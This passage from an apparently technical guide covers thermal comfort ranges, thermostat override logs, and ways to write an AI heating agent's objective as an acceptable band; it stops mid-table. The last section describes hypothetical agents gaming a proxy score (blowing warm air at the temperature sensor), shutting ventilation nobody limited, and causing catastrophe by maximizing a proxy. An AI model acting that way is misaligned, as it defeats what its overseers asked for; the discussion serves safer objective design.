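The first sorts the acceptability votes into one-degree bins of air temperature and keeps the bins in which at least 80% of people voted "acceptable". This gave 18 to 29°C for classrooms, 16 to 31°C for homes, and only two bins, 23 to 24°C, for offices.

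The second method estimates each person's neutral temperature from their sensation vote and the assumed sensitivity G, which Li and colleagues set to 0.4 points per degree. They then discard the lowest and highest tenths of these temperatures, and the range spans the remaining 80%. For offices, this range was far wider than 2°C and similar to the one for classrooms.

The office result differs so much because the first method is very sensitive when a curve is flat and close to the threshold. Suppose acceptability in offices is 81% at 23 and 24°C and 79% at every other whole degree from 20 to 26°C. The method would return a range of two degrees. If each figure rose by two points, it would return all seven degrees, and if each fell by three points, it would return none. The narrow range shows that about a fifth of office workers are unhappy at any temperature, not that workers notice every degree.

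To compare the methods' reliability, Li and colleagues split the records at random into one group of 80% and another of 20%, derived a range from each, and measured how far apart the two ranges were. They repeated this 500 times:

| Average difference between the two ranges | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Classrooms | 5.3°C | 0.2°C |
| Homes | 2.6°C | 0.2°C |
| Offices | 0.5°C | 0.04°C |
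| Other buildings | 2.6°C | 0.2°C |

They recommend the second method partly because it is more stable, but stability doesn't make it valid. The random split puts votes from the same buildings in both groups, so the test doesn't show how well a range would transfer to a new building. The first method's result for offices was also fairly stable, so chance alone doesn't explain the narrow range.

A more serious objection is that the second method measures how much people differ, not how much each tolerates. If half the people in a survey were comfortable only at 20°C and half only at 28°C, the method would return a range of 20 to 28°C, although no temperature in it would satisfy more than half of them. At the top of any range derived this way, the room is warmer than the neutral temperature of 90% of people.

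The method can produce a range even from a building whose temperature never changes. If an office stays at exactly 23°C and the votes have a standard deviation of one point, the estimated neutral temperatures have a standard deviation of 2.5°C, and the middle 80% of them span 6.4°C. With a G of 0.5, which Li and colleagues also tried, the span would be 5.1°C. They chose 0.4 because it gave results closer to those of the first method.

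Depending on building type and season, the second method gives ranges 7.4 to 12.2°C wide, compared with 2 to 6°C for the classes in ISO's 2005 edition. Li and colleagues conclude that the standards are too narrow, and suggest that European offices could relax both limits by 2°C, to between 18 and 28°C. But their ranges combine votes from people in different climates and different clothes, with and without fans. The range is also higher in the Asian records than in the European ones. These results are good evidence against applying one European range worldwide, but they don't show that the temperature in a single office could drift by 10°C without upsetting its staff.

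A more modest widening has better support. *Air temperature thresholds for indoor comfort and perceived air quality* (Zhang, Arens and Pasut, 2011) reports that occupants' acceptability votes were indistinguishable within certain temperature thresholds and dropped significantly beyond them. *Extending air temperature setpoints* (Hoyt, Arens and Zhang, 2014) reviews the RP-884 evidence and reports that occupants accept a range about 4 to 6°C wide as readily as a narrow one. That is roughly the width of class C and two or three times the width of class A.

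### What the extra precision costs

Hoyt and colleagues also estimated how much energy a narrow range uses. They simulated several versions of a three-storey American office and its ventilation in seven climates, from Miami to Duluth, Minnesota. The baseline heated to 21.1°C and cooled to 22.2°C, which left a deadband of only 1.1°C.

| Cooling starts at | Average saving in heating, cooling and fan energy |
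|---|---|
| 22.2°C | baseline |
| 23.3°C | 13% |
| 24.4°C | 23% |
| 25.6°C | 31% |
| 26.7°C | 37% |
| 27.8°C | 42% |

The first degree saves the most. Lowering the heating setpoint to 20°C saves another 10%. A range of 18.3 to 27.8°C saves 32% to 73%, depending on the climate, but Hoyt and colleagues say people would need fans or other personal devices to stay comfortable across that range.

They chose the baseline because it was the strictest range in common use, not the most typical one. Most real buildings would therefore save less. Based on their averages, an office that already waits until 24.4°C to start cooling would save about 18% by waiting until 26.7°C. Moving from class A limits to class C limits in both summer and winter would save at most about a third.

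These averages leave out one version of the building, in which raising the cooling setpoint saved little or nothing. Its ventilation always delivered at least 30% of a maximum airflow sized for the old, narrow range. That was enough cold air to cool rooms to the heating setpoint, where the heaters came on to stop them getting colder. In one simulated Chicago zone with this problem, the permitted range ran from 21.1 to 30°C, but the room was overcooled and spent more than half its occupied hours at the bottom of that range.

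Reducing the minimum airflow from 30% to 10% saved an average of 31% even with the narrow baseline range. In a field study that Hoyt and colleagues cite, a similar change halved complaints. So widening a range saves energy only if the equipment lets the temperature move within it, which a manager can check by looking at how room temperatures are distributed across the range.

### Paying for class A

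In the office of thirty, the 3-percentage-point difference in acceptability between the middle of class A and the outer part of class C comes to about one person. About six or seven others find the room unacceptable either way. A client who pays for class A to improve quality is therefore paying for a change that most of the dissatisfied occupants won't notice.

Those six or seven people disagree about whether the room should be warmer or cooler, so no common setting can help them all, but personal devices such as foot warmers and desk fans can. Hoyt and colleagues put the consumption of efficient devices at under 25 watts per person, at most a twentieth of what central heating and cooling use per occupant. Karmann and colleagues report much higher satisfaction in field studies of such devices, though they warn that few studies have covered long periods or many buildings.

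Acceptability falls outside the thresholds that Zhang, Arens and Pasut found, so a range can't be widened indefinitely, and a hospital ward may need tighter limits than an office. But ISO still lists its categories by how narrow their limits are. If a grade is meant to express quality, it would be better to base it on the share of occupants who say they are satisfied. An owner could then earn a good grade with fans, a looser dress code or a wider range, whichever worked.

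## What thermostat overrides show about a wrong setpoint

When someone changes the temperature an automatic system has chosen, which engineers call an override, they show that they wanted a different one. A manager can use a log of overrides to find out whether the setpoint is wrong, in which direction, and roughly how wide the acceptable range is. The log can provide evidence all year, while a survey records only what people think on the day they answer it. But people also change thermostats for reasons unrelated to comfort, and many uncomfortable people never touch one.

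### One line of a log

Suppose an office has a heating setpoint of 21°C. At 9:40 the room is at 20.5°C, and someone raises the setpoint to 23°C. The log records the time, both setpoints and the room temperature. A smart thermostat may also record the outdoor temperature, whether a motion sensor has detected anyone, and whether a person or a schedule made the previous change.

Somebody probably wanted the room warmer than 20.5°C at 9:40. They may have wanted 23°C, or they may have turned the dial past the temperature they wanted in the hope of heating the room faster. The log doesn't record who made the change, what they were wearing or whether their colleagues agreed.

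Bassett's *Capacity of Smart Thermostat Data to Identify Thermal Discomfort* compared thermostat data from homes with the residents' votes on whether they wanted to be warmer, cooler or neither. Classifiers trained on the thermostat data alone were poor at telling the three groups apart.

### From counts to a range

Overrides in a thermostat log should be compared by rate, because the count at each temperature also depends on how long the room stays at that temperature. Suppose an occupied room spends 1,000 quarter-hours at 22°C and 20 at 18°C, and people ask for more heat ten times at 22°C and five times at 18°C. The count makes 22°C look like the bigger problem, but the chance of a request in any quarter-hour is 1% at 22°C and 25% at 18°C.

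So the manager needs the chance of an override at each temperature, counting only the time when someone is there. Researchers usually estimate it with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no events:

chance of an override = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × T))

T is the room temperature, and a and b are numbers fitted to the log. Requests for "warmer" and "cooler" each have their own curve. For "warmer", b is negative, so the chance of a request falls as the room warms. For "cooler", b is positive, so the chance rises. The acceptable range is the set of temperatures where both chances are low.

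In *Using Occupant-Centric Control for Commercial HVAC Systems* (ASHRAE Journal, 2021), Gunay, Nagy and colleagues worked through an example with a year of data from 37 single-occupant offices. The occupants raised the setpoint 281 times, at an average room temperature of 21.3°C, and lowered it 231 times, at an average of 22.6°C. The researchers fitted one curve to the increases and another to the decreases, then added them together, and found that thermostat use was rarest between 21.5 and 23.5°C. For this building, they therefore suggest default setpoints of 21.5°C in the heating season and 23.5°C in the cooling season, the ends of the range that need the least heating and cooling.

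The resulting range is two degrees wide, as narrow as class A in the comfort standards, but that doesn't mean these people needed class A. The 512 overrides come to about 14 per person per year. If each occupant spent eight hours in the office on the days they came in, they overrode the thermostat in about one of every 430 quarter-hours. Twice that rate would still be very low. The width of the range depends on how many overrides the manager will tolerate, which is a choice like ASHRAE's decision to allow 20% of occupants to be dissatisfied.

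The range is also for the building as a whole, not for any one of its 37 occupants, who each made too few overrides to fit an individual curve. Their preferences differed a lot. The temperatures at which they asked for warmth had a standard deviation of 1.2°C. If those temperatures followed a bell curve, about one in seven requests for warmth came when the room was already above 22.6°C, the average temperature at which people asked for cooling. Each occupant had a separate office, so a manager with more data could set a range for each person.

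Where occupants can't adjust the thermostat, their complaints can be used instead of overrides. In *Modelling and analysis of unsolicited temperature setpoint change requests in office buildings*, Gunay, Shen and colleagues fitted similar models to hot and cold complaints from three large office buildings and thermostat changes from a fourth.

### Two groups of homes in Quebec

*Data-Driven Occupant-Thermostat Override Models for Winter Heating in Quebec* (Kaspar, Ouf and Eicker, 2024) includes the fitted numbers for its curves, so anyone can calculate a range from them. The researchers began with winter data from 701 homes with ecobee thermostats, whose owners can donate their data to researchers. To isolate overrides caused by discomfort, they kept only the 119 homes where people raised the setpoint more often when it was colder indoors (a correlation below -0.2). They divided these into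 64 "Average" homes and 55 "Tolerant" homes, where people overrode the setpoint at lower temperatures.

For the Average homes in the mornings and evenings, a is 17.8 and b is -1.03 for "warmer", and a is -26.4 and b is 1.00 for "cooler". These give the following chances of an override in the next hour:

| Room temperature | "Warmer" | "Cooler" | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19°C | 14.6% | 0.1% | 14.6% |
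| 20°C | 5.7% | 0.2% | 5.9% |
| 21°C | 2.1% | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| 22°C | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 23°C | 0.3% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| 24°C | 0.1% | 8.3% | 8.4% |

Overrides are rarest near 22°C, and the curve is fairly flat around it, like the curve of dissatisfaction in the PPD formula. If the limit is a 5% chance per hour of each kind of request, the acceptable range runs from 20.1 to 23.5°C. The same limit gives these ranges for both groups:

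| Time of day | Average homes | Tolerant homes |
|---|---|---|
| Morning and evening | 20.1–23.5°C | 18.3–19.8°C |
| Midday | 18.8–23.7°C | 17.8–23.2°C |
| Night | 18.7–25.0°C | 16.8–23.6°C |

The name "Tolerant" is misleading. In the mornings and evenings, when people use the thermostat most, the Tolerant homes have a range less than half as wide as the Average homes. Their occupants prefer colder rooms and object to 21°C more than the others do. A utility that lowered their heating further because they were "tolerant" would be moving the temperature in the direction they prefer, but it would be wrong to assume that they don't mind how warm it is.

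The ranges are widest at night, probably because people who are asleep don't adjust thermostats. The midday ranges have a similar problem. Kaspar and colleagues didn't know when each home was occupied, so they used a national estimate that people are at home 70% of the time and randomly removed 30% of the data. Real absences are concentrated in working hours, so the midday data probably still include many empty homes, where nobody was there to adjust the thermostat.

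The data also didn't cover rooms colder than any in which someone had made an override. Kaspar and colleagues assumed that people in those rooms would certainly turn up the heat, which makes the curves steeper than the recorded overrides alone would justify.

Their filter selected homes where temperature explained the overrides, so the study can't show how often temperature is the reason. Overrides in the other 582 homes may still have been about comfort, because overrides are so rare that their correlation with temperature would be weak even if discomfort caused every one. But Kaspar and colleagues cite an office study with the same pattern, in which seven of 20 occupants showed little or no link between raising the setpoint and any measured condition, such as indoor or outdoor temperature.

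### Do people react faster when they are more uncomfortable?

The sooner someone overrides a setting, the further it presumably was from what they wanted. Kane and Sharma (2019) tested this in *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, using data from 27,764 ecobee thermostats. They focused on 1,410 homes with a single occupant, to avoid mixing several people's behaviour, and used only those where the occupant had made at least ten manual changes. For each change, they measured its size and how long the person had been at home since the setpoint last changed.

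Half of the 2°F (1.1°C) changes came within 28 minutes, and half of the 8°F (4.4°C) changes within 15 minutes. The figures were the same for heating and cooling.

These times apply only to people who overrode the change within about two hours, although Kane and Sharma sometimes write as if half of all occupants would react that fast. Suppose a utility changes the setpoint by 2°F in 100 homes and occupants override it in ten of them, half within 28 minutes. Then occupants in only 5% of the homes have reacted in that time.

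The size of a change is also a poor measure of discomfort. Someone who notices that the schedule has just lowered the setpoint by 8°F can put it back before feeling cold. Few houses cool by 8°F in 15 minutes, so people who make such a large change that soon are probably reacting to the number on the display or the sound of the equipment. About a quarter of all the overrides came within ten minutes.

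In the doctoral thesis *Data–Driven Modeling of Dynamic Occupant Thermostat Override Behavior for Demand Response Applications*, Sharma (2025) reanalysed the same homes and calculated how well the size of a change predicts its timing. A model that ignored size was off by 62 minutes in heating and 64 in cooling, compared with 55 and 58 for a model that used it. Size and timing are related on average, but size is almost no help in predicting what one person will do.

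Sharma then compared three theories of when people override:

- In the delay theory, people act after a fixed time, whatever the temperature.
- In the comfort-zone theory, they act as soon as the temperature leaves their acceptable range.
- In the frustration theory, discomfort builds up while the room is too warm or too cold, and they act when it reaches a threshold.

In the third theory, a fraction α of a person's frustration carries over from one five-minute step to the next, and each step adds the number of degrees by which the room is off. Suppose α is 0.9 and the person overrides the thermostat when frustration reaches 5. A room that is 1°F too cold produces an override after seven steps, or 35 minutes. At 2°F too cold, it takes 15 minutes. At 0.4°F too cold, frustration levels off at 4 and the person never acts. If this theory is right, an acceptable range needs a time limit as well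 as temperature limits, because people will briefly put up with temperatures they wouldn't accept all afternoon.

Sharma's test doesn't show that the frustration theory is better than the other two. The test used 634 thermostats with at least 25 manual changes each. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, the three theories scored between 0.06 and 0.11, and the comfort-zone theory came first. On a second measure, where guessing gives 50%, all three scored below 50%. Sharma writes in one place that the frustration theory consistently did best, but correctly says in another that the results can't establish that it is better than the comfort-zone theory.

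### Habits, other people and appeals to save energy

These scores are low partly because people sometimes change a thermostat for reasons other than discomfort. Kane and Sharma assumed that discomfort caused the overrides, partly because nearly 60% of them increased energy use. But more than 40% reduced it. Some of the people who made those changes were too warm in winter or too cool in summer, while others may have been going to bed or leaving for work.

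Pathak, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments*, asked people directly. They sent short surveys to the phones of adults in 20 households in Massachusetts and Colorado, some just after a thermostat change and some at random times. The surveys asked what people had done in the past hour and why. Of 528 responses, 220 included a reason:

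| Reason | Responses |
|---|---|
| Reacting to discomfort | 118 |
| Conditions outdoors | 36 |
| Another person | 19 |
| Routine | 18 |
| A practical task, such as hearing a call | 17 |
| Cost | 1 |

(Some responses had more than one reason, and the table leaves out the less common ones.) In one response, the whole explanation was "Wife".

Pathak and colleagues conclude that 47% of the responses had at least partly non-thermal reasons. The responses also covered opening windows, closing blinds and changing clothes, so 47% isn't the share of thermostat overrides unrelated to comfort. Some of the reasons counted as non-thermal also concern temperature, such as closing the blinds ahead of the afternoon sun. The percentages come from 20 volunteer households over one autumn, so they won't apply everywhere. But the study can separate reasons that look identical in a log, which none of the larger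 studies can do.

Public appeals can also produce overrides. According to *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?* (2026), an emergency request to save energy in Michigan raised the share of thermostats on "hold", a manual setting that suspends the schedule, by about two percentage points. A household that turned its heating down that day did so to help in the emergency, so a thermostat that learned a new temperature preference from the change would have made a mistake.

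Sharma tried to remove routine overrides statistically. The method calculates how often each household makes changes at each time of day, and discards an override if its timing means habit is a more likely cause than discomfort. But a badly set schedule also causes discomfort at the same time every day. If the heating starts too late and someone turns it up at 7:00 every morning, the method may discard these overrides as routine, although they are the clearest evidence in the log that the schedule is wrong.

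ASHRAE Journal's *How Users Overriding Smart Thermostats Affects Energy Performance* (2021), an interview with the researcher Brent Huchuk, suggests that such regular patterns aren't common. Huchuk and colleagues had hoped to predict overrides by finding the conditions under which each thermostat's users repeatedly made them, but the conditions varied more than they expected, and most thermostats had few overrides to learn from. These results don't show whether people's preferences vary or whether the important conditions, such as clothing and visitors, were missing from the data. Either way, a manager shouldn't change a setpoint because of one override.

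### When the utility changes the setpoint

Overrides are easier to interpret when they follow a change the occupants didn't choose. Many examples come from demand response programmes, in which households let an electricity company adjust their thermostats for a few hours when demand is high, usually in return for a payment. The company knows which thermostats it changed, when, and by how much, so it can also count the households that didn't override the change.

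*A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* used data from 6,389 thermostats in North America in the summer of 2019. A typical event began around 3 p.m. and lasted three hours, and the override rate was 12.9%. People seem to override longer events much more often. Kane and Sharma cite a pilot programme in Massachusetts in which 10% of participants overrode or opted out of a three-hour event, and up to 30% did so in an eight-hour one. This fits the frustration theory, but a longer event also gives more people time to come home and notice the temperature.

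*Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* (2022), from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, looked for what predicts who will override. It used regression on about 5,000 enrolled households and compared seasons, indoor and outdoor temperatures, and housing types. Semi-detached homes generally had the highest override rates. A household's previous overrides were also an important predictor of its response to the next event.

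That last result might reflect a narrow acceptable range, a draughty house that heats up quickly when the cooling stops, or a habit of pressing the button. The regression can identify which households are likely to override, but not why. The remedy depends on the reason, since a narrow range calls for smaller changes and a draughty house calls for insulation.

The 87% who didn't override in the summer of 2019 weren't necessarily comfortable. Many people are out at 3 p.m. on a weekday, and in many programmes those who override lose their payment. Sitting through a hot afternoon to keep the payment doesn't show that a participant finds the temperature acceptable. The opposite mistake is to assume that everyone stays comfortable within a prescribed range. IBPSA-USA's *Effects of occupant thermostat override behavior on residential demand response*, which describes a simulation using the 701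 Quebec homes, warns that this assumption can overstate how much electricity a programme will save.

### Four patterns to look for

Suppose the manager of the office of thirty has a year of overrides. These patterns call for different responses:

- If the overrides are mostly in one direction and recur under similar conditions, the setpoint or the schedule is probably wrong. The manager should first check that the room reaches the setpoint, because if it doesn't, the equipment needs repair and a new setpoint won't help.
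- If overrides in the same zone go in opposite directions, people probably disagree. A new setpoint would only change who complains, so it is better to move desks or provide fans and heaters.
- If overrides cluster after an automatic change, that change was too large, too long or at the wrong time. The manager can correct the schedule and leave the daytime setpoint alone.
- If there are no overrides, the setpoint may be fine, or people may be unable or unwilling to use the thermostat. The manager has to ask them.

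It takes a fair number of overrides to show whether people tend to turn the setpoint up or down. Even if they were equally likely to do either, eight or more in a set of ten overrides would go the same way about one time in nine.

A university building in California had most of these patterns. In *Genie*, Balaji, Koh and colleagues (2016) followed 152 office zones there for 21 months, comparing wall thermostats with a web application that let people control their own zone. In one shared office, two people with conflicting preferences changed the setting several times a day. The average of their settings might have looked reasonable. Another user reported that the room was 64°F (18°C) with the setting at its maximum of 73°F (23°C), which is a fault and gives little evidence about the right setpoint.

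Some of the overrides weren't real. Balaji and colleagues found thermostats that registered frequent changes in the middle of the night, and one that registered an impossible jump of 12°F. They excluded these thermostats and ignored very small changes. A manager who skipped this step could have concluded that people strongly preferred a different temperature when the room was empty.

### What silence can mean

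In 81% of the office zones, people made fewer than five changes a month. Satisfaction was only one of the reasons some of them gave in interviews and a survey. One person couldn't reach the thermostat because it was in a neighbour's locked room. Another thought the thermostat had never done anything, which was nearly true, since by default the slider moved the setpoint by only 1°F (0.6°C) either way. An override log doesn't show these reasons, or that someone else had taped a folder to the ceiling to block cold air and others used space heaters, even in summer.

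The most heavily used thermostats all had a wider adjustment range than the default. People may use a thermostat more when it has a noticeable effect. But the building manager had widened the range where people complained, so these users may have been more uncomfortable to begin with.

People made fewer changes with the web application than with the wall thermostats, yet they rated their comfort higher, at 4.2 out of 5 compared with 2.9. So a drop in overrides after a change of controls can be a good sign, but it would be a bad one if the manager had achieved it by locking the thermostat.

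People can go years without reprogramming their thermostats. Méndez, Meier and colleagues, in *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?*, examined 1,263 California households from 2017 to 2025. They classed 63.4% as "passive", meaning that they kept the three factory schedules and used much the same temperatures throughout. The group's settings didn't change detectably even in 2020, when the pandemic kept many people at home. Méndez and colleagues suggest that the interface may be too complicated, that people get no feedback telling them to change anything, or that they are satisfied. The data don't show which of these explanations apply. Because the study concerns schedules, some of the "passive" households may have adjusted their thermostats by hand.

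One person's overrides can also hide the silence of most people in a room. If someone who sits next to the office thermostat likes 24°C and turns it up every morning, the log will look like strong evidence for a warmer setpoint. The other 29 people in the office may be too far away or too polite to turn it down again. One of the reasons Pathak and colleagues collected was "Others in the household would complain".

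Kane and Sharma found almost the same reaction times in their whole dataset as in the single-occupant homes, and took this as a sign that social factors have little effect. But the times would also be similar if one person in each household controlled the thermostat and the others went along with it. A log that doesn't identify the user can't rule this out.

### One discomfort, several overrides

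The number of overrides also depends on how people think a thermostat works. An ordinary thermostat switches the heating on until the room reaches the setpoint, so a higher setting doesn't heat the room faster. Kane and Sharma cite earlier research which found that about a third of people believe it does, as if they were opening a valve further.

Suppose someone in a room at 18°C wants 21°C but sets the thermostat to 25°C. When the room reaches 22°C, they are too warm and turn the thermostat down to 21°C. A program that learned from the chosen settings would first estimate their preference as 25°C. A program that counted the direction of each change would record one request for "warmer" and one for "cooler", which looks like two people in conflict. A better program would treat changes close together as one episode and give more weight to the final setting if the person leaves it alone.

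More than half of the manual changes in Kane and Sharma's data replaced a setting the user had made earlier. About 20% of users tended to make several further changes in a row, 52% made one, and 28% made none within an hour. Kane and Sharma attribute the repeated changes to the valve theory and the single corrections to people misjudging what temperature would suit them. This explanation is a guess, because the log would contain the same entries under either cause.

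The number of overrides also depends on how long the thermostat keeps a manual change. On an ecobee thermostat, a change can last two hours, four hours, until the next scheduled change, or indefinitely. Suppose someone works at home for eight hours and wants the room 2°C warmer than the schedule allows. Their discomfort with the schedule is the same whichever hold they use, but they have to override it four times a day with a two-hour hold and twice with a four-hour hold. With an indefinite hold, they override it once and may never touch the thermostat again.

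Manufacturers choose different defaults, so override counts from two brands aren't comparable. Huchuk suggests repeating the analysis with another manufacturer's data for this reason. Within one building, a manager can avoid the problem by measuring how long people keep the room away from the automatic setpoint, and by how many degrees. The person working at home would then be recorded as keeping the room 2°C away from the setpoint for eight hours a day, whichever hold setting the thermostat used.

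A manager can find out why people override the thermostat, and whether those who don't are content, by sending a one-question survey after some overrides and at some random times, as Pathak and colleagues did. The random surveys matter more because they also reach people who have never touched the thermostat.

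## Ways to write an AI agent's objective as an acceptable region

In the earlier examples, a manager read the surveys and the override log and then changed the setpoint. Suppose the manager of the thirty-person office now gives this job to an AI agent, which uses sensor readings, the weather forecast and the energy price to decide how much to heat or cool. It is winter, and the acceptable range is 20 to 24°C. Someone has to write that range into an objective the agent can compute with, and several obvious ways to do this make the agent aim for a single temperature again.

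### Penalties around a point and around a band

Some AI safety researchers take living bodies as their model. A body needs enough water, salt and warmth, but too much of any of them is also harmful. In a homeostatic reward, every variable therefore has a target, and the agent loses reward for missing it in either direction:

reward = −Σ wᵢ × (targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

The weight wᵢ sets how much variable i matters. Because misses are squared, one large miss lowers the reward more than several small ones. With equal weights, a room 4°C off its target lowers the reward by 16 units, while four rooms each 1°C off lower it by 4 units in total. The agent therefore gains most by working on whichever variable is furthest from its target. The reward can't rise above zero, so the agent can't keep increasing it by adding more heat.

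This formula fits Fanger's model of comfort quite well. Near neutral, predicted dissatisfaction rises with the square of the PMV, and for an office worker in winter clothes, each degree changes the PMV by about 0.22. The predicted share of dissatisfied people in a room d degrees from 22°C is therefore about d² percentage points higher than at 22°C. But the formula still describes a setpoint, because the agent gains by moving the room from 22.1 to 22.0°C. If energy isn't one of the variables, it will use any amount of energy to do so.

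A band penalty removes this incentive. It is zero everywhere inside the range, and outside it the penalty is the square of the distance to the nearest limit:

| Room temperature | Squared penalty around 22°C | Squared penalty outside 20–24°C |
|---|---|---|
| 18°C | 16 | 4 |
| 20°C | 4 | 0 |
| 22°C | 0 | 0 |
| 23.5°C | 2.25 | 0 |
| 24°C | 4 | 0 |
| 26°C | 16 | 4 |

The agent now has no reason to prefer 22°C to 23.5°C, so something else, usually energy, has to decide between them. Suppose keeping the room one degree warmer reduces the reward by c units. The agent then gets the most reward at 22 − c/2 degrees with the first penalty and at 20 − c/2 degrees with the band penalty. If c is 1, the room settles at 21.5°C with the first penalty and 19.5°C with the band penalty. If the energy price quadruples, these temperatures fall to 20°C and 18°C.

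The agent with the band penalty keeps the room slightly outside the band whenever heating has a cost, because a squared penalty is almost zero just below 20°C, while each fraction of a degree saves as much there as anywhere else. A linear penalty of, say, 3 units per degree works better. The agent then holds the room at exactly 20°C as long as c, the heating cost per degree, is below 3. Above 3, it does best to turn the heating off. When a designer adds penalties and costs together, the agent will break a limit whenever it gains more by doing so than it loses to the penalty.

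### One quantity to maximize, the rest as limits

Constrained optimization states the limits as separate conditions instead of including them in the sum. The manager tells the agent to use as little energy as possible while keeping the room between 20 and 24°C during occupied hours and the air fresh. However expensive energy becomes, the agent is not allowed to let the temperature fall below 20°C during those hours.

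A designer has to decide which requirements should be limits and which should be terms in a sum. Zhou, Chen and He (2026) argue in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that one merged score is valid only if the objectives are measurable, comparable with each other, stable across contexts and legitimately tradeable. In their example, an AI model's violation of someone's privacy should not become acceptable because its answer was helpful. In the office, energy use and half a degree of warmth inside the range meet all four conditions. Fresh air and energy use are probably not legitimately tradeable, since the company shouldn't save money by making its staff breathe stale air.

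Zhou and colleagues also argue that the agent has to work out which limits apply in each context. At night nobody needs 20°C, but the pipes must not freeze. In their account, the agent can act directly, ask a question, refuse, or pass the decision to a human. An agent that doesn't know whether Sunday's meeting will take place could ask before heating the building for it.

The drawback of constrained optimization is that the agent still pushes one quantity as far as the limits allow. It will keep the office at 20°C all winter, much as builders treat the minimum temperature in a building code as their target. If the sensor reads half a degree too high, the room will then be too cold for everyone. The agent will also exploit any variable that the manager forgot to limit. If the manager set no minimum for fresh air, the agent can close the ventilation to keep the room warm with less heating.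 On a night when the heating can't reach 20°C, no action meets all the limits, so the objective doesn't tell the agent what to do.

### Stopping at good enough

A satisficer accepts any option whose result is above a threshold. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea to describe people who, for example, stop looking for a flat once they find one that is good enough. According to *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026), a satisficer's target is a range of acceptable outcomes, and an agent behaves differently depending on whether it has reached that range.

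Their paper analyses a simple learning rule of this kind. The agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown results, and gives each one the value

value = (share of past trials spent on this option) × (its average result − S)

where S is the satisfaction level. It then picks the option with the highest value. Suppose the office agent has tried three heating schedules over 100 days, and counts a day as good if nobody complained:

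| Schedule | Days tried | Good days | Value if S = 0.80 | Value if S = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 54 (90%) | +0.060 | −0.048 |
| B | 20 | 19 (95%) | +0.030 | −0.006 |
| C | 20 | 14 (70%) | −0.020 | −0.056 |

With S at 0.80, the agent stays with A. B has a better record, but A is also good enough and the agent has tried it more often. With S at 0.98, none of the schedules is good enough, and the agent switches to B, one of the two it has tried least. If B continues to produce 95% good days, the agent returns to A after about 140 days and later goes back to C.

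Shinriki and colleagues found the same thing in simulations. When the satisfaction level was out of reach, the agent never stopped exploring, and adjusting the level in light of the evidence reduced its losses. A level copied from a comfort standard may also be out of reach. In the surveys that Karmann and colleagues analysed, only 2% of buildings reached 80% satisfaction by ASHRAE's current definition. In most buildings, an agent that used this rule with 80% as its satisfaction level would keep experimenting on the staff indefinitely.

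If the level S lies between the average results of the best and second-best options, only the best option qualifies, and satisficing becomes the same as optimizing. Even with a lower level, the definition allows the agent to choose the option with the highest average result. For example, an agent required to provide at least eight comfortable hours a day could still take extreme measures to provide ten.

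### A random choice among the better options

A quantilizer limits how extreme the agent's choice can be. It starts from a base distribution, which is a set of actions with a probability for each. For the office, this could be the heating schedules that human managers have used, weighted by frequency of use. The agent ranks these schedules by expected result and picks at random from the best n percent.

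If n is 10, the agent is at most ten times as likely as the human managers to choose any given schedule. If one in 10,000 of their schedules would burst the pipes, the agent will do so at most one time in 1,000. This limit holds even if the agent's scoring is wrong, because it follows from the random choice alone.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a small example of a faulty score. It concerns a language model with three possible outputs, but they could equally be three heating schedules. The score is 60% true quality and 40% something irrelevant:

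| Option | Base probability | True quality | Irrelevant part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

In the office, option 3 might be a schedule that blows warm air straight at the temperature sensor. It is rare and it is the worst of the three, but it has the highest score. From these numbers, one can work out how different agents would do:

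| Rule | Chance of option 3 | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the base distribution | 2% | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, best 50% | 4% | 0.88 |
| Quantilizer, best 10% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Maximize the score | 100% | 0.40 |

The score is useful up to a point. It separates option 1 from option 2, and the mild quantilizer gets nearly all of that benefit. As the agent becomes more selective, option 3 makes up a larger share of what remains.

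*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in another calculated example. As optimization got stronger, true reward rose from 0.31 to about 0.67, then fell to 0.40. With a second faulty score, true reward fell from the start. A method that allowed only bounded changes ended at a true reward of 0.60 with the first score, but only 0.04 with the second, even though the second score itself was 0.87. Staying close to the base distribution protects against errors that are rare in it, but not against errors that are already common there, as they would be if half the managers' schedules came from buildings with a badly placed sensor.

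According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. But if something keeps the agent close enough to a base distribution, there is always some proxy, however little information it contains, that improves on current performance. The theorem supports the idea behind quantilizers, but it only proves that such a proxy exists. It doesn't give designers a way to find one or to determine how selective the agent can safely be.

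### Several totals, never added together

Satisficers and quantilizers usually rank options by a single score, so someone still has to combine comfort, energy and air quality into that score. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that avoids combining them.

The agent starts with a model of its world, made up of states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state. The world can't return to an earlier state, which the designer can easily ensure by including the time in the state. The designer also chooses several measures, and every step adds some amount to each, giving a total for each measure at the end of the task.

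The user then gives the agent an aspiration set, which contains all the combinations of expected totals that count as acceptable. It has to be convex, meaning that if two points are in the set, everything on the straight line between them is too. Dima and colleagues use shopping as an example. Someone who wants ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples, for at most €1 each would accept every combination in which

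oranges + apples = 10 and cost ≤ 10

The agent does not maximize any of the three quantities. The shape of the set specifies which trade-offs the user allows, just as a comfort zone specifies the allowed trade-offs between temperature and air speed.

For the office, take two measures over a day with ten occupied hours, energy used and hours inside the comfort zone. The manager asks for at most 70 kWh and at least 8 hours. Before acting, the agent has to know whether this is feasible, so it calculates the expected totals of a few policies, which are complete rules for what to do in each state:

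| Policy | Energy | Hours in the zone |
|---|---|---|
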